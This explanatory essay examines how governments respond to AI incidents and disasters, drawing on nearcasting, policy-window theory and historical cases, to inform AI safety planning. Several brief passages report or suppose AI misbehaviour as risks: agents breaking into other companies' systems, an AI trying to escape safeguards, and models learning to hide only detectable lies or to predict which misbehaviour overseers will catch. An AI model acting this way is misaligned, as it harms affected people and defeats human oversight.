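# Government reactions to AI incidents, and how safety plans can account for them

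## What does it mean to treat government reactions as part of a safety plan?

An AI safety plan sets out what developers, governments and researchers should do to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Much of the detail is usually technical, such as which tests a company should run on a model or when it should hold a model back. But a plan also rests on assumptions about law and politics, which planners often leave unstated.

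Suppose two planners are advising a company, and both expect transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did) within five years. One assumes that today's laws will still be in force when it arrives. The other thinks a serious AI incident next year might well change those laws. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, is misused, or acts without authorization. After a bad one, a government might pass a licensing law, order a halt, negotiate with rival states, or spend heavily to build AI faster, and any of these would change the company's options. The two planners could therefore give the company different advice even if they agreed on every technical question.

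### Nearcasting and the unchanged world

Assuming that the future will resemble the present is reasonable, and Holden Karnofsky (2022) turned it into a method in *AI strategy nearcasting*. Nearcasting means answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives soon, in a world much like today's. He adapted the word from nowcasting. FiveThirtyEight's Now-Cast, for example, projected who would win an election if it were held that day, which is easier than projecting the result months ahead.

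Karnofsky was trying to decide what to do about AI and what to fund, and he found that many actions that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another. Assuming one concrete scenario lets a planner reach definite answers first and then ask how the real future might differ. He also argued that thinking ahead is most valuable if transformative AI comes very soon, because that would leave the least time to react. He hoped that people who repeated the exercise as the world changed would learn from how their answers shifted. But he expected any nearcast to "look pretty silly in at least some respects" in hindsight.

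His own scenario concerns an imaginary company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its models by methods familiar in 2022, rewarding behaviour that human judges approve of. Nobody knows much about what goes on inside a model. AI has many new commercial uses, but it cannot yet fully automate science, and the economy is not growing explosively (Karnofsky's threshold is 30 percent a year). Magma can also delay deploying a system by six to 24 months for safety without worrying that a competitor will deploy a less safe one in the meantime.

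This list does not mention law, which is covered by the general assumption that the world has changed little. Karnofsky did consider politics elsewhere. He gave Magma a hypothetical agency, IAIA, to work alongside, and *Success without dignity* allows that a decisive demonstration of danger could help move policymakers towards a regime of standards and monitoring. But the scenario assumes that IAIA exists, and nothing Magma's models do leads to its creation.

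Karnofsky noted that if transformative AI is a year away and the world still looks like today's, the transition must be extremely fast. He thought reality would probably differ from his scenario on this point. If the approach takes several years, there is time for incidents to happen and for governments to respond, and "today's laws" may be one of the first assumptions to become outdated.

### Exogenous and endogenous policy

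Economists use the terms exogenous and endogenous for the difference between the two planners. A variable is exogenous to a model when its value comes from outside and nothing in the model affects it, and endogenous when the model's other variables determine it.

Suppose a teenager with an eleven o'clock curfew is planning a month of evenings out. If she treats the curfew as exogenous, she plans thirty evenings that end at eleven. But if she comes home at three in the morning in the first week, her parents may move the curfew to nine, stop lending her the car, or say nothing. The curfew is endogenous because her own behavior helps determine it, so her plan for the third week should account for what she does in the first.

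A planner can treat policy as exogenous and still expect it to change. One who assumes that a new AI law will take effect in 2028 whatever happens is treating policy as exogenous, because no event in the plan can speed up the law or stop it. Treating policy as endogenous means assuming only that the plan's own events are among the causes of policy. Policy may still be hard to predict, and it may also change for other reasons. The teenager cannot be sure what her parents will do, and they might change the curfew for reasons of their own. Elections and court rulings will likewise change AI law for reasons that have little to do with AI.

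### The loop

Those causes run in a circle, which has five steps.

1. **Capability and deployment.** Developers build more capable systems and put them to use. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expects the pull towards deployment to grow, because systems will prove useful in testing and because more and more actors, some of them less careful than others, will be able to build them.
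2. **Incident.** A system fails, or someone misuses one, or a model turns out to do something that officials had not expected. Any single deployment may carry a small risk, but as Carlsmith notes, small risks accumulate over time and across many actors.
3. **Attention.** The public and policymakers notice the event and connect it with AI.
4. **Policy.** Governments respond, often with whatever proposal is ready when the chance comes.
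5. **Changed capability and deployment.** The response alters what developers build, how fast they build it and who may use it. That changes the odds of the next incident, and the circle starts again.

Any of these links can fail. The link from incident to attention is unreliable because the amount of damage does not determine how much notice people take. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares two cyberattacks that predate capable AI agents. In 2015 attackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 a ransomware gang hit the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel carrier, but not the pipeline's controls. The company suspended operations anyway, drivers queued to panic-buy petrol, and the White House intervened. The American attack was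 less technically sophisticated than the Ukrainian one but disrupted more people's ordinary lives.

Attention can also fail to lead to policy. According to the same post, COVID-19 caused 15 to 35 million excess deaths, yet governments have since done surprisingly little to prevent another pandemic, even though stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring wastewater are well-understood measures. International arrangements are even less developed. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that rules requiring companies to report AI incidents are spreading, but that no working criteria exist for deciding when an incident calls for international coordination.

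Carlsmith offers the drug industry as a hopeful example of the last link, from policy back to deployment. Pharmaceutical companies compete hard and gain from being first, yet they have not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces raised the minimum level of safety.

### What sets the loop off, and what comes out

Sorting the triggers is useful because people blame different parties for them. In a system failure, the AI does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, as when AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, and suspicion falls on the developer and its testing. In a case of misuse, the AI does what a user asks, and the user is at fault. In 2025, Anthropic partly disrupted a hacking campaign in which an AI agent running on its own product, Claude Code, did most of the work. Anthropic argued that the abilities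 the attackers had exploited also make Claude crucial for defending against such attacks, which turned the incident into an argument for deploying the technology.

A capability surprise is a release or demonstration that shows abilities policymakers did not expect, whether or not it does harm. The classic example comes from outside AI. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". The public was still frightened, because a country that could put up a small satellite might later put up a larger one with nuclear warheads. According to *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the launch led to a burst of policy and funding decisions meant to speed up American research and development.

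Governments can respond to an event with binding rules, which are laws, regulations, orders or treaties that someone can enforce. They can seek or accept voluntary commitments, which are promises by companies that nobody can enforce. They can make international agreements, which overlap with binding rules when they are treaties but are worth treating separately because rival states have to consent. They can also promote faster AI development with money, procurement or lighter regulation. Safety planners tend to forget this last kind of reaction, which the US response to Sputnik illustrates.

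Governments may respond to an AI incident by promoting AI, even when the incident kills people. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the example of a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help. AI's part in it would be hard to prove, the crisis response would probably use AI heavily, and the pandemic could become a reason to adopt AI faster in medicine and biosecurity. A striking military success would encourage adoption more directly, since generals who see what AI does for targeting will want more of it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, derives conditions under which a limited disaster speeds up the race between developers.

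### Warning shots and the reaction lag

Writers on AI safety call some of these events warning shots. Here, the term means an event short of catastrophe that *could* make people take a larger future danger seriously. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term's use in the field to Paul Christiano's 2019 article "What failure looks like". It distinguishes a broad sense, any AI-caused event that inspires concern, from a narrow sense that requires disastrous consequences such as mass death. If an AI system tries to escape its safeguards and is caught before it does any harm, that is a warning shot only in the broad sense.

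The word "could" distinguishes this definition from the many that build the reaction into the term. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo defines a warning shot as an event that causes a substantial fraction of the relevant people to become substantially more worried about existential risk from AI and more supportive of work on it. He later specified that "substantial" meant changing the minds of more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive. A commenter on the post objected that this is a very high bar, which COVID-19 would probably not meet for pandemics and perhaps no future event would meet for any existential risk. The commenter instead expected a steady run of smaller scandals, such as AI employees embezzling funds and AI assistants threatening their users, which would persuade most people that there was a serious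 problem without converting half the sceptics.

Defining a warning shot as an event that changes minds also makes "warning shots will change minds" true by definition, so the claim gives a planner no information. Carlsmith instead uses the term for misaligned power-seeking (an AI system trying to gain influence in ways its designers did not intend) that people observe and correct in comparatively weak systems. His definition leaves open whether anyone then draws the right lesson, and a planner needs that question left open.

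Even a good reaction can arrive too late. The reaction lag is the time from an incident becoming public to a resulting rule taking effect, including the months between a vote and the date on which companies must comply. In Karnofsky's scenario, the company Magma could build transformative AI in about a year and then hold it back for six to 24 months. If an incident happened today and the resulting rule took two years to come into force, it would apply before deployment only if Magma held the AI back for at least about a year. Some responses are faster, such as a company recalling a product.

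### Two opposite errors

If planners ignore how governments will react to incidents, a reaction may remove something the plan depends on. Suppose a company intends to spend the last year before transformative AI using its most capable models for safety research. If an incident leads a government to suspend those models, the research stops too. Planners may also miss a chance to influence events. *Preparing for a warning shot*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, makes this point against people who think that worlds with warning shots will turn out well without preparation. If the default response could be good or bad, preparation may determine which it is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how to turn a warning shot into useful change as an open research question, and notes that evidence some people find convincing leaves others unmoved.

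The opposite error is to rely on reactions that will not come. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Holly Elmore (2025) writes that she has lost count of the allies who told her "we just have to hope for warning shots". Carlsmith quotes an argument for this hope from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who reasoned in 2020 that if progress is gradual and the danger is real, people should see signs of the danger well before catastrophe, and presumably will not continue with systems that keep failing in horrible ways.

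Carlsmith finds this overoptimistic. People can recognize a problem without solving it, and some apparent solutions only hide it. For example, a developer who penalizes a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that would be detected. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch, so warnings could become rarer while the problem remains. And some actors will go ahead regardless, because they think the risk is low or want the profit. Carlsmith compares the situation to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still growing when he wrote.

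*Warning shots for AI existential risk* similarly concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will produce an appropriate response. It counts a response as appropriate only if it restrains AI development enough to avert existential risk. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to a book arguing against building superintelligence, expresses more doubt that alarming events will come at all, and argues that society is not prepared to take full advantage of them. Neither judgement rules out smaller reactions, such as a reporting law, a suspended product or a new research subsidy, and any of these could disrupt a plan that assumed nothing would change.

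So a single plan can contain both errors. A planner might count on the next serious incident to lead to a strict licensing law, without considering that it could lead to a Sputnik-style funding programme instead.

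## How does an accident lead to a law, and how often does it?

Political scientists have studied how disasters lead to laws since the 1980s, mostly through earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. They can explain fairly well how a disaster led to a law in the cases where it did, but they know much less about how often this happens. A statistical study of 85 countries found no sign that worse disasters lead to more improvement in policy. A planner who expects the next serious AI incident to produce a licensing law is therefore relying on a pattern that seems familiar from history (people die, the public is outraged, and the legislature acts) but whose frequency is poorly known.

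### Three streams and a window

The American political scientist John Kingdon proposed the standard account in 1984, after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon thought that officials noticing a problem, civil servants drawing up options and politicians picking one could happen in any order. As Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), he treated these activities as three separate streams.

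The problem stream consists of the problems competing for officials' attention. Officials can deal seriously with only a few at a time, and their choice depends heavily on who tells a persuasive story. The policy stream consists of proposals. Researchers, congressional staff and interest groups circulate drafts for years, revising them until they look workable and affordable and elected politicians might accept them. The politics stream concerns whether those politicians want to act, which may depend on the national mood or on who won the last election.

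Major change becomes possible when the three streams meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. Attention can jump to a new problem quickly, but a workable proposal takes much longer to develop, so someone who starts drafting after the accident will usually be too late. Cairney and Zahariadis add that officials may give a problem sustained attention only when they know a solution already exists. Kingdon believed many windows open, but most close before anyone uses them.

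People who use accidents to promote a policy are called policy entrepreneurs. They may be legislators, lobbyists, officials or private citizens, and they typically have a favourite proposal and are waiting for a problem to attach it to. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, describes what they need: a persuasive story, a moment when policymakers will listen, and a solution that is ready before they draw attention to the problem. After an accident, they argue that their proposal would have prevented it or reduced the harm.

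The argument can succeed even when the proposal has little to do with the accident. One example from Petridou and colleagues is how George W. Bush and Dick Cheney used the political climate after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to make the case for invading Iraq. Anyone predicting a reaction should therefore look at the proposals already in circulation as well as the event.

Planners can use Kingdon's account to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how likely a law is. Researchers have applied it widely (Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 substantial applications between 2000 and 2014), partly because its terms are flexible enough to fit almost any political system. That flexibility also makes it easy to say afterwards that the streams met, or that they didn't.

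### Why some disasters draw more attention than others

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem, though he also applied it to powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who specializes in disasters, narrowed the term to events that are sudden and relatively rare, according to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). Under his definition, the event must also cause harm, or reveal possible future harm, to a particular area or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of it at virtually the same time. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 does not fit because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place.

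Birkland calls such events *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract. In a 2019 conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, he says that his theory works only in retrospect, and that researchers can learn how "focal" an event was only by watching what happens afterwards, which he does for about two years in his own work.

Researchers do have some idea of what affects the response to an accident. In lecture slides titled *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005), Birkland models attention as depending on media coverage, deaths and damage, the number of people the event might affect, the number of groups that speak up, and the tone of the debate about existing policy. DeLeo and colleagues emphasize suddenness. If officials can plausibly say nobody could have foreseen the harm, they can blame chance rather than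 human failure, which changes what people think needs fixing.

The comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes in Birkland's slides shows that whether a disaster leads to a law depends heavily on the people already working on the problem. California passed the Field Act, which set standards for school buildings, in the same year as the 1933 Long Beach earthquake. After the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, it passed a law on building near faults in 1972, a hospital safety law in 1973 and a law creating a Seismic Safety Commission in 1975. It even passed a law on the safety of essential public buildings in 1986 after an earthquake in Mexico City. Birkland found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had influenced state policy to a similar degree.

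He offers several reasons. Seismologists and engineers formed a large professional community that kept pressing for action between earthquakes, whereas the equivalent community for hurricanes was small. Earthquakes come without warning, so people dread them more and have more reason to prepare buildings in advance. Several large earthquakes also struck the same state. Protecting people from earthquakes is mostly a matter of engineering, while protecting them from hurricanes often means restricting where they can build, which is unpopular. The United States created a national earthquake programme in 1977 but had no comparable programme for wind until 2004.

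### How attention fades

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described what usually happens next, using American concern about the environment as his example. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists his five stages. In the first, the problem may already be quite bad, but only some experts and interest groups are worried. The second is "alarmed discovery", when a dramatic event makes the public notice the problem and people are enthusiastic about solving it quickly. In the third, people realize that a solution would take money or changes to how they live. In the fourth, interest gradually declines as some people become discouraged, others become bored, and a newer problem takes over. In the fifth, the original problem gets only occasional attention, though it may be no closer to being solved.

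The same 1985 paper found that government organizational activity on an issue peaked either during the peak of public concern or immediately after it. Delay alone can therefore help opponents of a new law. Birkland describes a contest over time, in which supporters try to pass a law while the public is alarmed and opponents try to prolong the debate until people start considering the costs.

However, laws passed during the alarm can outlast it. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of aviation security, which changed around the world after the September 2001 attacks and did not change back when public attention moved on.

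### Two drug laws

American drug law shows each of these pieces. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists episodes of unsafe drugs among the crises that led to regulation. Two of these episodes, 25 years apart, followed nearly the same course.

In the early 1930s the main federal law on medicines dated from 1906. It banned adulterated and misbranded drugs but did not require a company to test a drug for safety before selling it. In June 1933 Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace the law. The bill was mainly about labelling, advertising, food and cosmetics. Medicine makers and advertisers fought it, and four years later Congress still had not passed it.

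In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and the company had checked the flavour and appearance but not the toxicity. Reports of deaths reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mid-October. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and selling it as a "solution" would have broken no federal law.

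The deaths supplied the problem that Copeland's bill had lacked. By December he had introduced a measure on drug safety, and Congress amended the larger bill to require companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. Most of the act took effect a year later, but the section on new drugs applied immediately, so the reaction lag for that section was about eight months.

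The next stalled bill was about drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the cost of medicines in December 1959, and in April 1961 he introduced a bill that would have made companies license their patented drugs to competitors after three years. It would also have required evidence that drugs worked. By June 1962 opponents in the Senate had stripped out much of the bill.

Thalidomide, a sedative, had meanwhile caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Its West German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961. The FDA had never approved it, because a reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept asking for better safety data. The American company had still given samples to more than a thousand doctors. Few Americans paid attention until 15 July 1962, when the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story about Kelsey. Congress restored much of the bill's drug regulation,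 and John Kennedy signed the bill on 10 October, 87 days after the story appeared and almost eleven months after the German withdrawal.

The final law dropped the compulsory licences and was no longer mainly about prices. Companies now had to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA had to approve it. Under the 1938 law, an application had taken effect automatically if the agency did not object in time. The effectiveness requirement would not have kept thalidomide off the market, since the drug worked as a sedative. The requirement was in the law because Kefauver's bill had included it before most Americans had heard of thalidomide.

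In both cases Congress moved quickly because much of the work was already done. The sulfanilamide law passed eight months after the deaths but five years after the first bill, so a planner who used only the shorter figure would badly underestimate how long it takes to develop a law from nothing. The 1962 case also shows that a disaster can change a country's law even when most of the victims live elsewhere. Balleisen lists the "proximity" of a crisis among the factors that decide whether reform is significant or cosmetic, and he means more than physical distance. The 1962 crisis felt close because Americans could easily see that they might have had the same drug at home.

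### Two oil spills

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990, almost 17 months later. The act made companies responsible for more of the cost of a spill, required them to have response plans, and required new tankers to have double hulls. It phased out existing single-hulled tankers on a timetable that ran to 2015, so the double-hull requirement took 25 years to have its full effect.

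The explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on 20 April 2010 killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The government estimated that the well released roughly 200 million gallons, many times what the *Exxon Valdez* spilled. In July the House of Representatives passed a broad bill on offshore drilling by 209 votes to 193, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2012 Congress passed a law that sent most of the civil penalties to the Gulf region, but the law dealt with restoring the coast rather than making drilling safer. Balleisen's slides list Deepwater Horizon, with a question mark, as a case of limited or cosmetic change.

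Congress responded more strongly to the smaller spill in 1989 than to the larger one in 2010. One difference is that it already had a bill waiting in 1989. According to the publisher's summary of Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), outrage over the *Exxon Valdez* ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil spill legislation. Members had spent much of that time arguing about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws on liability, and after the spill they settled the argument in favour of the states. In 2010 Congress had no comparable bill that both parties had nearly agreed on. Senators from oil-producing states objected to removing the limit on what companies would have to pay, and the proposals became part of a wider fight over energy and climate policy. After Republicans won the House that November, there was little chance of a broad drilling law.

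The setting probably mattered too. Birkland argues that pictures of oil-covered animals in what people saw as untouched wilderness made the Alaskan spill unusually shocking, and that a spill in an already industrialized area might have seemed like one more insult to the environment. The Gulf coast was full of refineries and drilling platforms, and many people there worked in the industry. When the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling in May 2010, some of the region's politicians soon campaigned against the suspension.

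Further accidents also kept attention on the issue in 1989 and 1990. Three more ships spilled oil in American waters within about a day of each other in June 1989, and a tanker fouled beaches in southern California the following February. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that opportunities for policy change tend to arise from accumulated experience rather than single events. Congress had no similar run of large spills to react to after Deepwater Horizon.

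After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the Interior Department broke up the agency that had overseen offshore drilling, and within six months it had issued new binding rules on well design and workplace safety. Existing law already gave it the authority to do this, which also reduced the pressure on Congress. Congress passed no major safety law, so the government's response counts as a fairly quick success only if binding agency rules are counted as well as legislation.

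Nobody can say how much each difference contributed, because there were only two spills and they differed in so many ways. Whether a bill was already waiting is the difference that best explains the drug cases too.

### What happened in 85 countries

Case studies can show how a disaster leads to reform, but testing whether disasters generally do so requires studying many countries, including those where nothing happened. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) did this in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*.

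The researchers measured policy using the Hyogo Framework for Action, a 2005 international agreement on reducing disaster risk. It listed 22 activities in five areas: making risk reduction a priority, assessing risks and giving early warning, education and research, reducing the underlying causes of risk, and preparing to respond. Governments rated their own progress on each from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement) in four rounds of reports between 2007 and 2015. The researchers averaged each country's scores for the first two rounds and for the last two, then subtracted the earlier average from the later one, so a country that went from 2.5 to 3.0 would have a policy change of +0.5.

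For hazards they used EM-DAT, an international database of disasters. It includes an event if at least ten people died or 100 were affected, or if the government declared an emergency or the country called for international help. It covers floods, storms and earthquakes but also droughts, wildfires and epidemics. The researchers recorded the number of events, the deaths, the people affected and the economic losses. They then compared each country with its own past:

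hazard index = average for 2007–2011 ÷ long-term average for the same country

An index above 1 means the country had a worse period than usual. The researchers chose this method because they were testing the hypothesis that *exceptional* events cause reform, and a flood that is exceptional in one country may be routine in another. Australia's 21 deaths from floods and storms gave it an index of 2.94, while Canada's 15 gave it only 0.41. Neither country's policy score changed much (0 for Australia and +0.05 for Canada).

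Of the countries that had filed usable reports, 94 had scores for both periods, and 85 of those also had a recorded hazard between 2007 and 2011. Some measures had missing data, most seriously economic losses, which were available for only 59 countries.

Most governments reported progress. Scores rose in 63 countries, fell in 17 and stayed the same in six (the published counts add up to 86, one more than the sample). But scores did not rise more in the countries that had suffered more, and the association was very weak and slightly negative.

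The study estimated the relationship between countries' hazard index and their improvement with the Theil–Sen method, which takes the median slope of the lines between every pair of countries on a graph, so that a few extreme countries cannot dominate the result. The slopes averaged −0.08 across the different measures and baselines. Taken at face value, this means that a country whose hazard index was one point higher improved by 0.08 points less on the five-point scale. The individual slopes ranged from −1.19 to 0.34, and only six were statistically significant.

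Nohrstedt and colleagues tested this result in several ways. They calculated the long-term average over 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, and they examined policy areas, income groups and types of hazard separately. Since a country that starts near the top of the scale has little room to improve, they also recalculated each change relative to the starting score. The overall result stayed the same. Some results for economic losses were exceptions. Countries with heavier losses made more progress in two of the five policy areas, national priorities and preparedness, but this depended on which baseline the researchers used.

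The association is weak on average, but countries differed widely. Japan and Chile both had economic losses far above their usual levels, in Japan's case partly because of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that led to the Fukushima nuclear accident. Chile then reported the second-largest improvement in the sample (+0.85), while Japan reported none. If a disaster prompts reform in one country but uses up the money and attention for reform in another, the two effects could cancel out, and the study would find no association even though disasters affected reform in both countries.

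### What the study can and cannot tell a planner

The most obvious limitation is that governments graded themselves. Officials in different countries may have understood the scale differently, or been more or less generous, and no outsider checked the scores systematically. The researchers compared the reports with independent literature only for Swaziland and Chile, which had the largest improvements. They argue that governments had little reason to cheat, since the scheme was voluntary and no money depended on the results. That makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, but honest officials could still have used the scale in different ways.

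The study's timing could also hide some policy responses. It compares hazards in 2007–2011 with the change in policy between that period and 2011–2015. If a country had a flood in 2008 and passed a good law in 2009, the law would raise its starting score and could make its later improvement look smaller. A reform that took ten years would not show up. Balleisen thinks responses to a crisis often take a decade or more, because governments need time to work out what went wrong and to write and apply the rules.

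The scores also cover more than law, including public education and early warning systems, so a government could pass a strict building code without changing its average very much. The study therefore cannot give the probability that a disaster will lead to a binding rule.

Finally, the study covers natural hazards, whereas AI is a new technology that companies build and sell. Governments might react more strongly to an AI accident, because a developer can be blamed, investigated and fined, much as Massengill was, and because a single accident may expose obvious gaps in the law on a new technology. But the reaction might also be weaker, because developers can hire lobbyists to resist regulation and lawmakers know far less about AI agents than about floods. The study doesn't show which of these effects is larger.

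### The disasters missing from the list

The history of regulation nevertheless seems full of disasters that led to laws. Balleisen's examples go back to the mining accidents, railway accidents and cholera epidemics of the nineteenth century. But because a list like this starts from the reforms, it can show that disasters led to many important laws, but not how often disasters lead to such laws.

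Suppose that 100 serious accidents happen and ten lead to major laws. A historian who writes about the ten laws will find an accident behind every one. A reader might then conclude that accidents reliably produce laws, even though only one in ten did, because the history leaves out the 90 accidents that led to no reform. Statisticians call this selection bias.

Even with good evidence, it is easy to overestimate how often accidents lead to laws. Birkland's slides show six American earthquakes that each triggered a change in policy. This is a fair way to teach students how reform happens, but it doesn't show how often it happens, because the examples include no earthquakes that left policy unchanged. The sulfanilamide and thalidomide cases have the same problem, because they are famous for the laws that followed.

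Disasters that changed little are harder to remember, but researchers have found some. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but do not often lead to policy change, partly because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. The publisher's summary of *After Disaster* says that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results than the *Exxon Valdez* spill because the politics of nuclear power were already so polarized. An earlier disaster can even weaken the response to a later one. Birkland concludes in *Lessons of Disaster* that the September 2001 attacks seem to have had a negative effect on the reaction to Hurricane Katrina.

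Counting laws can also overstate how much governments learn. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster does not by itself show learning, since many such laws only give existing programmes more money.

### What base rate should a planner use?

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which something happened. To calculate one for disasters and laws, a researcher would need to list every accident above some threshold of harm, including forgotten ones, and record which led to a binding rule within a fixed time. None of the studies described here does this for new technologies, so a planner is guessing if they give a serious accident, for example, a 30 percent chance of producing a law.

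The evidence supports some rough judgements. An accident is likely to get attention, because most disasters lead to at least a temporary increase in media coverage and official interest. Any particular accident will probably not lead to a major new statute, if Kingdon was right that most policy windows close unused, although he based this on interviews and case studies rather than a count. The size of a disaster is a poor guide to whether reform will follow. The results from 85 countries give no reason to think that twice the damage makes reform twice as likely, and the two oil spills support the same conclusion.

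A planner can improve on the rough figure by looking at the politics before the incident. A law should be much more likely if a bill already exists, has survived years of argument and is held up by only one or two disputes. It should be less likely if the parties are already divided over the subject, or if nobody has written a proposal covering that kind of accident. Agencies with existing powers may act within months either way, so a plan needs separate estimates for an agency rule and a new statute.

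## Why do rules made after a disaster sometimes miss the danger?

Lawmakers who act quickly after a disaster often do so before anyone knows what caused it. Some of the rules they make miss the cause of the danger, cost more than the protection is worth, or add to the risk. A planner who expects an incident to lead to a law should therefore also ask what the law would target.

Rules that miss the danger often do so because of one of four mistakes. People may blame the wrong cause. Legislators may adopt an old proposal written for a different problem. Officials may prepare so hard for a repeat of the last disaster that they neglect other kinds. Or a government may pass something that looks like reform, and the demand for real reform then fades.

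### Blaming the wrong cause

Most people judge how likely a danger is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explained how this habit can grow into a mistaken belief that a whole country shares, a process they called an availability cascade.

1. A striking event or story makes a danger easy to picture.
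2. People who know little about the danger take their view from others who seem worried. Each new believer makes the belief look better supported to the next person.
3. People who doubt the story keep quiet or play along, because they want to avoid disapproval.
4. More people are now repeating the claim and fewer are disputing it, so examples come to mind even more easily and the claim seems more plausible still.

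This process can happen even when everyone acts reasonably, because it makes sense to follow the people around you if you have no information of your own. But activists, companies and officials who understand the process can start it on purpose.

The article's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal there with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold it to the school board for a dollar. A school and houses followed. After the canal overflowed in 1976, newspapers reported children with burns, nauseating smells and black sludge. Tests of some basements found carcinogens at low levels that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not consider threatening.

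A resident named Lois Gibbs went door to door with a petition and urged neighbours to report every symptom, even a few extra pimples. The local health department replied with blood-count figures but did not explain them, so the figures reassured nobody. In August 1978 the state health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. Scientists who urged caution risked being accused of a cover-up.

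In 1980 someone leaked a study, not yet reviewed by other scientists, that found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Residents then held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Jimmy Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which set aside $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. By 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion.

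Scientists later rejected the chromosome study, and the state health department's follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among residents. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved the waste posed a significant risk to anyone. In their account, people blamed the chemicals for illnesses that were imaginary or had other causes, including the panic.

Kuran and Sunstein may go too far. After their article appeared, state researchers who had followed former Love Canal residents for longer reported more premature births than expected. The EPA had also been drafting a law on waste dumps before Love Canal made the news, so Superfund did not depend on Love Canal being dangerous. Kuran and Sunstein also accept that cascades can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

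### Old proposals for new problems

The authors of a bill that is ready when a policy window opens may have designed it for something else.

In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), the Yale law professor Roberta Romano makes this complaint about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals and the bankruptcies of several large companies. The act required independent audit committees, limited what else auditors could sell their clients, and made companies report on their internal financial controls. Reformers had been promoting such ideas for some time.

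Congress copied the Sarbanes-Oxley rule on internal controls from a 1991 law about banks. That law required banks to send reports on their controls, confirmed by an auditor, to the regulators who examined them. Sarbanes-Oxley extended the requirement to public companies of all sizes and kinds, and according to Romano nobody analysed what that would cost. Congress did not exempt even the smallest companies from the auditor's confirmation until it passed another act eight years later.

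It is less clear whether the act failed. Romano (2005), in *Quack Corporate Governance*, found four studies of whether independent audit committees improve company performance, and none showed any relation. But performance is a poor test of rules meant to keep accounts honest, since a company can perform badly and still report its losses accurately. She also argues that little research supported the act's main reforms as a way to prevent audit failures. That is a good reason to think Congress was guessing, though the reforms may still have worked.

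### Preparing for the last disaster

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government reorganized its emergency management around terrorism. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had spent much of the 1990s helping states and towns prepare for floods and storms. In 2003 it became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, which gave FEMA's preparedness work to a separate office.

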